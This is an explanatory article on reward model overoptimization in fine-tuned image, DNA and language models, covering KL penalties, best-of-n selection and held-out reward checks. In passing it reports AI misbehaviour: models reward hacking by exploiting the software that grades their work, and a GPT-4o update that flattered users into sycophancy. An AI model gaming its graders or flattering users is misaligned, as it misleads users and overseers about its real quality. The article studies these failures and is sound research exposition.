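# Checking a fine-tuned model for overoptimization with a modified or held-out reward

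## What are a nominal reward, a genuine reward and overoptimization?

A generative model is trained on a large collection of examples to produce new data, such as images, text or DNA sequences. Developers often train the model further, or fine-tune it, so that its outputs score higher on a numerical measure of quality called the reward. The reward usually only approximates what the developers care about, so if fine-tuning goes on long enough, the scores can keep rising while a person would judge the outputs to be getting worse. Researchers call this overoptimization, and they usually check for it by scoring the outputs with something other than the reward used in fine-tuning.

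### Generative models and reward functions

Fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model. In work on images and biology, this is often a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes a little at each step until an image or a sequence remains. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, is a diffusion model that also takes a written prompt as input. A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Pre-training teaches both kinds of model to imitate a distribution, such as the pictures on the web or the DNA of humans. The probability that the pre-trained model produces the output $x$ is written $p_{\text{pre}}(x)$. Developers usually want more than imitation, such as attractive pictures or DNA that switches on a gene in one type of cell.

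A reward function $r$ takes an output and returns a number. Some rewards are plain computations. For example, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to make images that compress well, among other goals. Nobody can compute beauty that way, so developers train a separate neural network, a reward model, on examples that people have judged. A common one in this literature is the LAION Aesthetic Predictor, a small network on top of CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image into a list of numbers. Its training data comprise more than 400,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, according to *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024). Other reward models, such as PickScore and Human Preference Score v2, which Clark and colleagues also used, learn from people's choices between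 two images generated for the same prompt. In biology, reward models learn from laboratory measurements instead of human judgments. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, used a dataset of about 700,000 DNA sequences, each 200 letters long, with a measurement of how active each one is in cells.

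### Ways to optimise a reward

Reinforcement learning treats generation as a series of decisions, one for each denoising step in a diffusion model. The reward model scores only the finished image. In the training loop described in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the current model generates a batch of samples, an update makes the steps that led to high-scoring samples more likely, and the loop repeats. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps each update small so that no single batch can change the model too much. PPO uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from a black box such as a physics simulation. However, PPO requires a lot of memory. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that PPO must hold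 three models in memory at once, including the reward model and a reference copy, usually of the pre-trained model.

Backpropagation through the reward gets more information from each sample. If the reward is a neural network, its gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the score, and backpropagation carries that gradient through the denoising steps to the generative model's parameters. Clark and colleagues found that this raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement learning. Following the gradient through only the last step or few steps worked better than following it through the whole chain, where gradients can become extremely large. The method requires a differentiable reward, so if the real reward comes from a simulation or an experiment, the developer must first train a differentiable approximation of it, which introduces its own errors.

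In best-of-$n$ sampling, the developer draws $n$ outputs for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the generative model. This works well when the pre-trained model produces good outputs fairly often, but it wastes most of the computation when good outputs are rare. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-$n$ with reinforcement learning on language models and observed overoptimization with both. Selecting outputs by an imperfect reward is therefore enough to cause overoptimization, even when the model is not trained on that reward.

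### KL divergence

All of these methods move the outputs away from what the pre-trained model would have produced. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. Draw an output from the new model, take the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the pre-trained one, and average over many draws:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}\right].$$

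The result is zero when the two distributions agree. It grows as the new model concentrates on outputs that used to be rare, and becomes infinite if the new model can produce something that the pre-trained model never could.

Developers use the KL divergence as a penalty during fine-tuning. They maximise the average reward minus $\alpha$ times the divergence, where $\alpha$ is a positive number of their choosing. This problem has an exact solution:

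$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}.$$

The ideal fine-tuned model multiplies the old probability of each output by a factor that grows with the output's reward. If one image scores $\alpha$ more than another, fine-tuning multiplies its odds against the other by $e$, about 2.7. An output that had zero probability before still has zero probability, whatever its reward. Without the penalty, such outputs are no longer ruled out, and the optimiser may settle on the highest-scoring of all possible arrangements of pixels, which may not resemble a picture.

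Staying close helps because a reward model tends to be accurate near its training data, which often resemble the generative model's training data. But the two datasets may not cover the same regions. Uehara and colleagues point out that a model can stay well within the range of natural DNA and still reach a region where the reward model had few training examples, so they subtract a separate penalty for the reward model's uncertainty.

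The KL divergence also serves as an odometer. Gao and colleagues plotted their scores against it to see how quality changed as a model moved away from its starting point. For best-of-n the distance follows from $n$ alone, with no need to measure anything:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With one sample the KL divergence is 0, with 1,000 samples it is about 6, and with 60,000 it is about 10. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence for a comparable gain in reward. A small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour, and a large change may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly two different methods have optimised, although it works well for tracking one method over time.

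### Nominal and genuine reward

The word "reward" has so far covered both the number that the optimiser sees and the quality that the number is supposed to track. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, keep the two apart. The genuine reward, $r^\star$, is the quality itself: what human raters would think of an image, or how strongly a DNA sequence binds to a given protein. The nominal reward, $r$, is the function that fine-tuning maximises, and it usually comes from fitting a model to a finite number of labelled examples:

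$$r = \arg\min_{r'\in\mathcal{F}} \sum_i \left(r^\star(x^{(i)}) - r'(x^{(i)})\right)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that the chosen type of network can represent, and $r$ is the one whose predictions are closest to the labels. The formula uses $r^\star$ only at the labelled examples $x^{(i)}$. Everywhere else $r$ is an extrapolation, and the usual statistical guarantee on its error applies only to outputs drawn from the same distribution as the examples.

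Papers on language models mostly call the nominal reward the "proxy" reward and the genuine one the "gold" reward. "Proxy" matches "nominal" exactly, but in the experiments that made "gold" popular, the word refers to another neural network. Gao and colleagues needed a great many judgements, and human judgements cost money, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels and optimised language models against them. Because the gold reward is a model, researchers can easily compute it at every stage of a run. However, it is genuine only by definition within the experiment, and people might not agree with its scores.

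The same worry applies, in a milder form, to real human ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences, treats the judgements of hired labellers in a controlled setting as reflecting what later users want, as Lambert observes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on the method. A reward model could predict the labellers' judgements perfectly and still be only a nominal reward if the goal is to satisfy the users.

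### Overoptimization, reward hacking and overfitting

Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the nominal reward while the genuine reward stalls or falls. Typically both rise at first, because outputs that people like tend to score well. Once the easy improvements run out, the genuine reward peaks and declines while the nominal reward keeps rising. A reward that is harmless in a short training run can therefore seriously harm the model in a longer one.

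Lambert recounts a well-known case in *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his book. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model agreed with almost anything users told it, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. The training had included a reward learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on standard benchmarks, and users in comparison tests preferred it to the previous version. Expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

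"Reward hacking" is a related term whose usage varies. Clark and colleagues apply it to a fine-tuned image model that lost its variety and kept producing nearly the same high-scoring image. Lambert uses it for present-day systems that exploit the software grading their work instead of doing the task. Both uses refer to a particular behaviour, whereas overoptimization describes how two scores change relative to each other. One can occur without the other. If raters judge each image on its own, a thousand copies of one lovely picture have a high average genuine reward, so scoring outputs one at a time cannot reveal the loss of variety. Uehara and colleagues therefore measure diversity separately, as the average distance between pairs of outputs. They use "reward collapse" for the combined failure, in which a model keeps producing the same poor sample.

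Overfitting is easy to confuse with overoptimization, but the two call for different checks. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same metric. An overoptimized model has become better at earning the nominal reward, even on new examples, but that reward no longer tracks the goal. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an image model for aesthetic score on the names of 45 common animals, as Clark and colleagues did, and then asks for an animal that was not on the list. A drop in the aesthetic score would be a sign of overfitting. If the score stays high but the picture is poor, the model is overoptimized, and testing it on more new animals won't reveal this as long as the same predictor does the scoring.

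Lambert concludes that overoptimization is a problem of measurement, not generalisation. This is right about the fine-tuned model but not entirely right about the reward model, which often fails to generalise and gives high scores to outputs unlike any in its training data. Other reward model faults have nothing to do with unfamiliar data. For example, an aesthetic predictor that takes only the image as input can't measure whether the image matches the prompt, even if it is trained on ten times as many ratings.

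### The two kinds of second score

For example, someone asks a fine-tuned image model for a dog and gets a glowing landscape with no dog in it, which the LAION predictor rates highly. Uehara and colleagues ran into this problem when the predictor gave high scores to nearly identical images regardless of the prompt. There are two ways to score the landscape again.

A modified reward corrects the known fault and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. In this example, it could keep the predictor's score if the picture contains a dog and return zero otherwise. A held-out reward comes from a separate model, dataset or test that the fine-tuning never used. For the landscape, PickScore could serve, since it was trained on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. For DNA, where nobody can spot a bad sequence by eye, Uehara and colleagues set aside part of the laboratory data before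 fine-tuning and trained a separate scoring model on it.

The modified reward can miss failures that its designer didn't anticipate. It gives the landscape a zero because it was written to catch missing dogs, but a beautiful dog with five legs would pass. The held-out reward doesn't depend on anyone anticipating the failure, but it is usually a learned model too, so it may wrongly reward the same things as the nominal reward.

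The nominal reward can rise because the pictures are improving or because the model is exploiting the predictor's mistakes. A second score can show which is happening, provided it does not make the same mistakes.

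## Why can the reward used in training not certify the fine-tuned model?

The nominal reward of any output is its genuine reward plus an error:

$$r(x) = r^\star(x) + e(x).$$

Fine-tuning raises the average of $r$, and it can do this by improving the outputs or by raising the average error in $r$. The training curve looks the same in both cases, so a rising curve shows that the optimiser works, but shows that the outputs have improved only if the average error has not changed. The usual accuracy guarantee for a learned reward can't establish that the error is unchanged, because it applies to the reward model's training data and fine-tuning changes which outputs appear.

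### What a reward model's accuracy covers

Suppose a developer fits the reward model by least squares to $m$ labelled examples drawn from a distribution $p_{\text{lab}}$. Under mild conditions, Uehara and colleagues note, the fitted reward satisfies with high probability

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{lab}}}\left[(r^\star(x)-r(x))^2\right] = O\!\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{Cap}(\mathcal{F})/m}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Cap}(\mathcal{F})$ measures how flexible the chosen type of network is. Four times as many labels halve the bound.

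The left-hand side is an average over $p_{\text{lab}}$, so it places no limit on the error for outputs that $p_{\text{lab}}$ never produces. It can also be small despite large errors on rare outputs. An error of 10 on one output in a hundred adds as much to the mean squared error as an error of 1 on every output. Testing the reward model on labelled examples kept out of its training gives an unbiased estimate of this average, but a low estimate still doesn't rule out large errors on outputs that are rare or absent under $p_{\text{lab}}$.

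### How fine-tuning moves the outputs

With a KL penalty of strength $\alpha$, the ideal fine-tuned model produces each output with probability proportional to $p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}$. Suppose a pre-trained model makes a plain image with probability 0.9 and a striking one with probability 0.1, and never makes a certain pattern of coloured noise. The nominal rewards for these three images are 1, 2 and 10, respectively. The fine-tuned model makes the striking image 23% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$. The noise pattern's probability stays at zero for any $\alpha > 0$, but if the developer drops the penalty by setting $\alpha = 0$, the noise pattern becomes the optimum.

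Uehara and colleagues state the contrast in general form. As $\alpha$ tends to 0, the target concentrates on the first of these outputs, while fixing $\alpha$ at 0 gives the second:

$$\arg\max_{x:\,p_{\text{pre}}(x)>0} r(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_{x} r(x).$$

This distinction is less reassuring for language models than it seems, because a standard language model gives every permitted sequence of tokens some positive probability, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A string of gibberish may be too rare to appear in a billion samples and still have a probability above zero. As $\alpha$ tends to 0, the target moves to the highest-scoring string, even if that string is gibberish, so protecting a language model requires a penalty that stays reasonably large.

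Even a large penalty can't correct the reward's mistakes. *GARDO* (2025) shows for image models that if two outputs were equally likely before fine-tuning, their odds afterwards depend only on the difference in nominal reward. If the nominal reward is higher for the worse output, the fine-tuned model produces it more often than the better one. Raising $\alpha$ reduces this imbalance but never reverses it.

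Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, bounds how far the target can move. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{pre}}}\left[e^{2r(x)/\alpha}\right]}.$$

This bound grows without limit as $\alpha$ tends to 0, and Tang offers it as an explanation of reward collapse. However, total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information about how far the model has moved. The result shows that the guarantee of closeness disappears as the penalty weakens, but not that the model has moved far.

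### Best of 100

Optimisation also favours outputs whose errors happen to be positive, which inflates the score even when every output resembles the reward model's training data. Suppose the genuine reward and the error are independent across a pre-trained model's outputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer draws 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest nominal reward.

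The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. The nominal reward is the sum of two standard normals, genuine reward and error, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ and the winner's nominal score averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.55$. Genuine reward and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the winner's score, or about 1.77. Selection alone raised the average error from 0 to 1.77, since the reward model did not change and all 100 candidates came from the pre-trained model.

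Suppose a second scorer, whose errors are independent of the first scorer's, scores the winners again. Two reward models trained on similar data may well share errors. The second scorer wasn't used to choose the winners, so its errors on them average 0 and the fresh scores average 1.77, the genuine value. A single winner's fresh score is as noisy as the original scorer's score for an ordinary output, so the developer has to average over many prompts.

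In this example, the genuine reward rose from 0 to 1.77, and it would reach about 2.29 with 1,000 candidates. The nominal reward also rose but overstated the gain by a factor of two, which is inflation without overoptimization. The genuine reward would stall or fall only if the errors were distributed differently.

### A bound on the average error

The density ratio $p(x)/p_{\text{pre}}(x)$ is the factor by which fine-tuning or selection multiplies the probability of an output. The average error after fine-tuning equals the average, over the pre-trained model's outputs, of the error times this ratio. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

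$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[e(x)] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{pre}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}\right)^{2}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{pre}}}\!\left[e(x)^2\right]}.$$

The second factor is the root mean square error before fine-tuning. The first measures the shift. For best-of-$n$ the density ratio is $nF(x)^{n-1}$, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives, where $F(x)$ is the share of the pre-trained model's outputs that score no higher than $x$. If no two outputs tie, $F$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the mean square is

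$$\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}.$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives an equivalent result. Its chi-squared divergence, $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, is the same mean square minus 1.

At $n = 100$ the mean square is about 50 and its root is about 7.1. The root mean square error in the example above is 1, so the bound on the average error is about 7.1. The actual average error was 1.77, about a quarter of the bound.

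The limit is loose because it also has to cover more harmful patterns of error. Suppose the genuine reward is the same as before, but the error is 10 on a random 1% of outputs and 0 on the rest. The root mean square error is still 1. Nearly every output with an error outscores every output without one, and a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one output with an error. The winner's average error is about 6.3, close to the limit, and its average genuine reward is only about 1.1, compared with about 1.5 for $n = 30$. The genuine reward therefore falls as the nominal reward keeps climbing, although the mean squared error is the same as in the harmless example. A developer who validates a reward model by its mean squared error alone can't tell the two cases apart.

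Knowing more about the errors gives a tighter bound. If their tails are no heavier than those of a standard normal, an inequality that Mroueh applies to rewards also applies to errors and limits their average to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about 2.7 for best-of-100. Without such knowledge, something like the looser bound is unavoidable. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves that for any method of choosing among a model's samples, there is a problem on which the method falls short of some better model by at least a quarter of the square root of the product of the mean squared error and that better model's mean squared density ratio.

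The error depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size, so a large shift does not necessarily bring a large error. Wahi gives a small example with three equally likely outputs. All three are worthless, but the nominal reward wrongly gives the second a score of 1, so the average error is 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 reduces the average error to 0.15, with a KL divergence of 0.28. A much smaller shift, to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, raises the average error to 0.40, with a KL divergence of only 0.013.

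### Selection, unfamiliar outputs and omissions

Ordinary noise in the reward is enough to cause selection errors, as in the best-of-100 example, even when the outputs are familiar and the reward model has no systematic fault. More labelled data reduces these errors, and a new score with independent errors removes them from the average.

Errors outside the training distribution are different because they need not average 0 there, even before selection. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared language models fine-tuned on the same nominal reward with and without a KL penalty. The model without the penalty moved far from its starting point and performed much worse. This is consistent with the reward model overrating unfamiliar responses, although stronger selection would shift the result in the same direction. More labels help only if they come from the new region. Where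 such labels are missing, Uehara and colleagues use both their uncertainty penalty and the KL penalty. They argue that the uncertainty penalty can't prevent invalid designs on its own because it doesn't use the pre-trained model.

A reward can also omit something people want, or misjudge it systematically. It may then be wrong about even the most ordinary outputs, so optimisation can do harm without moving the model far from its starting point. Wahi works through a case with five possible outputs in which the most common, with probability 0.5, is worthless but has a nominal score of 0.9. The average genuine reward starts at 0.31, and both best-of-$n$ and KL-penalised optimisation lower it from there because they concentrate on that common output. More labels of the same kind would repeat the omission, and so would a second scorer trained on them, even if its noise were independent. Only a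 score that includes the missing requirement can expose the problem.

### Heavy-tailed error

KL penalties are the standard protection against overoptimization, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case involving heavy-tailed distributions where the penalties may not help at all. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

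Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ falls as $1/t^3$. One output in a trillion then has an error above 10,000. If a fine-tuned model produces such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, its average error rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. The divergence is small because it averages the logarithms of probability ratios, and only one output in a thousand has a large ratio. With normally distributed errors, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 50,000.

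Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the nominal reward is heavy-tailed under the pre-trained model, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some fine-tuned model reaches the score within the limit. If the genuine reward is light-tailed, their gain in genuine reward approaches zero as the KL limit does. Tang derives the formula for the ideal fine-tuned model on the condition that $e^{r(x)/\alpha}$ has a finite average over the pre-trained model's outputs. With a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite for every $\alpha$, so the formula does not apply and the penalised objective has no maximum.

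The mean squared density ratio does reflect the rare outputs, and is about a million in the one-in-a-trillion example. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, therefore replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is the logarithm of this mean square. They prove that it limits the average nominal reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws. Best-of-$n$ is safer than KL-penalised training in this respect, because it can't multiply any output's probability by more than $n$. But even when the average nominal reward stays finite, its increase can come entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, and only outputs scoring above a threshold are kept, their average genuine reward returns to its starting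 value as the threshold rises.

Existing reward models do not seem to have this problem in ordinary use. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. They did not search every sequence, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that the errors are light-tailed. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To test their method on heavy tails, they had to create them by raising scores to the sixth power or higher.

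Light-tailed errors alone do not make the nominal reward safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the genuine reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. In experiments on language models, however, the genuine reward has peaked and then fallen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are related in practice, and they give an example in which quality is standard normal. Outputs within one standard deviation of average get scores with normal errors of variance 4, and all others get exact scores. The errors average 0 at every level of quality. But the highest scores go almost entirely to outputs in the middle range with large positive errors, so average quality stops rising as the score threshold for selecting outputs increases. The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0, but a direct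 calculation gives 1, because outputs at the top of the middle range need the smallest errors to pass the threshold.

### When the nominal reward is enough

Some errors in the nominal reward are harmless. If it exceeds the genuine reward by the same constant for every output, it still ranks all outputs correctly, so optimising it also optimises the genuine reward.

A small enough shift is also safe if the errors have known limits. When every error lies in an interval of width $M$, the average error can change by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, a standard inequality that Wahi applies to this problem. Suppose a reward on a scale from 1 to 10 is never wrong by more than half a point, so $M = 1$. If fine-tuning raises the average reward by 0.3 with a KL divergence of 0.02, the average error has risen by at most 0.1, so the genuine reward has risen by at least 0.2 and the nominal reward certifies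 an improvement. But the average error can never change by more than $M$, so the inequality is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 2, which happens in best-of-$n$ at about 20 samples. A developer also rarely knows $M$ for a learned reward.

Error bars offer a similar guarantee over longer distances. If the genuine reward is always within $g(x)$ of the nominal reward $r(x)$, then $r(x) - g(x)$ never exceeds the genuine reward. Uehara and colleagues build such a lower estimate by training several reward models on resampled data and taking the lowest prediction. Their theory requires a type of network that can represent the genuine reward exactly. This condition fails if, for example, the reward model never receives the prompt that an image is supposed to match. Every resampled model then lacks the same information, and they may agree closely on a wrong score.

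A reward that measures the goal itself has no error to exploit. For example, a developer who wants only images that compress to small files can use the compressed file size as the reward. Such a reward is exact only for the property it measures. If the developer also wants the images to look good, file size no longer measures the whole goal and is a nominal reward like any other. Similarly, a parser can establish that a program is in the right format but not that it does the right thing, and a test suite usually covers only some of the requirements.

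## What does the nominal reward hide when the genuine reward is known?

To measure the error in a nominal reward, researchers need a problem in which they can look up the genuine reward of every output. Such problems are rare, because people mostly use a nominal reward when the genuine one is too slow or expensive to obtain. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a large reward model as the genuine reward. Uehara and colleagues chose a DNA problem so small that laboratory measurements cover nearly every possible answer. In both experiments, the models with the highest nominal rewards did not have the highest genuine rewards.

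### A reward model as the truth

The gold reward model in the 2022 experiment came from OpenAI's earlier work on human feedback. It labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained the nominal reward models on 90,000 labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each nominal reward and scored its answers with the gold model along the way. They set the starting model's average score to 0 and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

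Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold scores followed two simple curves, the first for best-of-$n$ and the second for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how fast the improvement wears off. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. As Gao and colleagues note, the second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

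They found both formulas by trial and error, which would normally make them suspect. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had results for at most 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted how the gold score would change up to 60,000 samples.

### Where the gold score peaks

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so the peaks are at

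$$d_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Putting these back into the formulas gives peak scores of $\alpha^2/4\beta$ and $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. (Gao and colleagues label a plot of the highest best-of-$n$ scores with $\alpha/2\beta$, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.)

The paper plots its coefficients without printing their values, so this illustration uses round numbers. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples per prompt. The score falls to 0.95 at 1,000 samples and to 0.66 at 60,000. A developer who drew 60,000 samples would use about 400 times as much computation as at the peak and lose a third of the improvement.

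For reinforcement learning, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The gold score then peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20. In the experiment, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while a single value of $\alpha$ fitted all sizes. If $\beta$ drops by a quarter to 0.3, the peak moves to a KL divergence of about 106 and the gold score there rises to 3.1. In the best-of-$n$ example, the same proportional drop in $\beta$ moves the peak only from a KL divergence of 4 to about 7.

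This sensitivity makes the reinforcement learning peak hard to forecast. A developer who estimates $\beta$ at 0.3 when it is really 0.4 would expect the peak at five times the correct KL divergence, and would keep training well after the gold score had started to fall. Estimating $\beta$ requires gold scores, which are available only in an experiment like this one.

### The nominal score past the peak

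While the gold score levelled off and fell, the nominal score kept rising. At large distances it grew roughly in proportion to $d$. Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted it well, and their extrapolations were too low. When they fitted the gold formulas to the nominal scores anyway, $\beta$ for best-of-$n$ was much smaller than for the gold scores. A developer who used the nominal curve to decide when to stop would therefore stop far too late.

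The nominal and gold reward models disagreed about answers to one riddle in the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The nominal model, which had 12 million parameters, picked the best of $n$ answers, and the gold model scored that answer.

| Samples | Chosen answer | Nominal score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
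| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples the method chose the right answer, but with thirty it replaced it with a worse one that had a higher nominal score. Scores for a single question vary much more than averages over many questions, so the gold column doesn't follow the smooth curve. The nominal column never falls, because adding candidates can't lower the highest score.

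The nominal score also misleads when a developer compares two runs. At the same KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty reached higher nominal scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The same nominal score also corresponded to different gold scores for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. At low nominal scores, reinforcement learning had the lower gold score, but it went on to reach a higher peak.

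Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not overoptimize the nominal reward any faster. Its gold score rose less, because it started from better answers, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its nominal and gold scores was almost the same.

Normally distributed noise that is independent of quality can't explain the decline, since it only inflates the nominal score, as in the best-of-100 example. Gao and colleagues expect the decline to come mostly from unfamiliar outputs. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep preferring them past the point where length helps. This explanation fits reinforcement learning better than best-of-$n$, which only picks among answers that the starting model already gives. The reward models were trained on that same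 model's answers, so the best-of-$n$ decline has to come from answers that were rare in the training data or from large errors on ordinary ones.

### Measured DNA binding

The gold scores are true only by definition, but the DNA task of Uehara and colleagues uses laboratory measurements. The model generates DNA sequences eight letters long, and the genuine reward is how strongly each one binds to a human transcription factor, a protein that attaches to DNA and helps control genes. Only $4^8 = 65{,}536$ such sequences exist, and the dataset has 65,792 entries, so the genuine reward of a generated sequence is known. The researchers pre-trained a diffusion model on the whole dataset but deliberately trained the nominal reward on half of it so that it would make mistakes.

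The paper compares six ways of raising the nominal reward. Its own method, ELEGANT, backpropagates through the reward with a KL penalty and learns which starting noise to use. "No KL penalty" is the same method without the penalty or the learned noise. Two other variants without a penalty try to limit overoptimization by updating only some of the denoising steps. Fixed truncation updates the last fifth, and random truncation varies the range during training. PPO uses a KL penalty. Guidance steers the pre-trained model during generation, using a classifier that recognises the top tenth of sequences.

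| Method | Nominal reward | Genuine reward | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Random truncation | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Fixed truncation | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Guidance | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

Three methods tie for first place by nominal reward but rank third, fourth and joint last by genuine reward. ELEGANT, which has the highest genuine reward, ranks below all three by nominal reward.

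The methods tie because the last layer of the reward network maps every score into the range from 0 to 1, so differences in quality between methods that reach 1.0 can't appear in the score. The nominal reward is also a poor guide to quality below 1.0. ELEGANT and PPO differ by 0.002 in nominal reward but by 0.04 in genuine reward, with a reported margin of 0.01 on each genuine figure. Guidance has a nominal reward 0.19 lower than the method with no penalty, but its sequences bind just as well.

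A small reward gap doesn't prove quality either. Guidance has the smallest gap in the table but is tied for the lowest genuine reward, because it optimised less and so had less error to exploit.

All six methods probably did improve on the pre-trained model. Its average nominal reward was 0.45, and its genuine reward was probably close to that, since the nominal reward was learned from the same kind of sequences. If so, the genuine reward still rose by about 0.31 without the penalty, while the nominal reward rose by 0.55. The table gives only final scores, so it can't show whether the unpenalised model's genuine reward was once higher and then fell. ELEGANT's better result suggests that it may have been, but ELEGANT also learns its starting noise, and the comparison has no unpenalised run that stopped early. Gao and colleagues found that early stopping did as well as a penalty, but the DNA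 results don't show whether it would have done so here.

Uehara and colleagues attribute overoptimization to outputs that stray outside the training data, but that can hardly fully explain it in this task, because the pre-training data contain practically every possible sequence. If the half used for the nominal reward was chosen at random, the reward's errors are probably more like the selection errors in best-of-100, in that some sequences happen to score too high and the optimiser finds them. The model without a penalty produced the same sequence in all 1,000 sampled outputs, so its result depended on the reward network's error for that one sequence. A penalised model spreads its output over many sequences, so its result depends less on any single error.

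### Fine-tuning without a reward model

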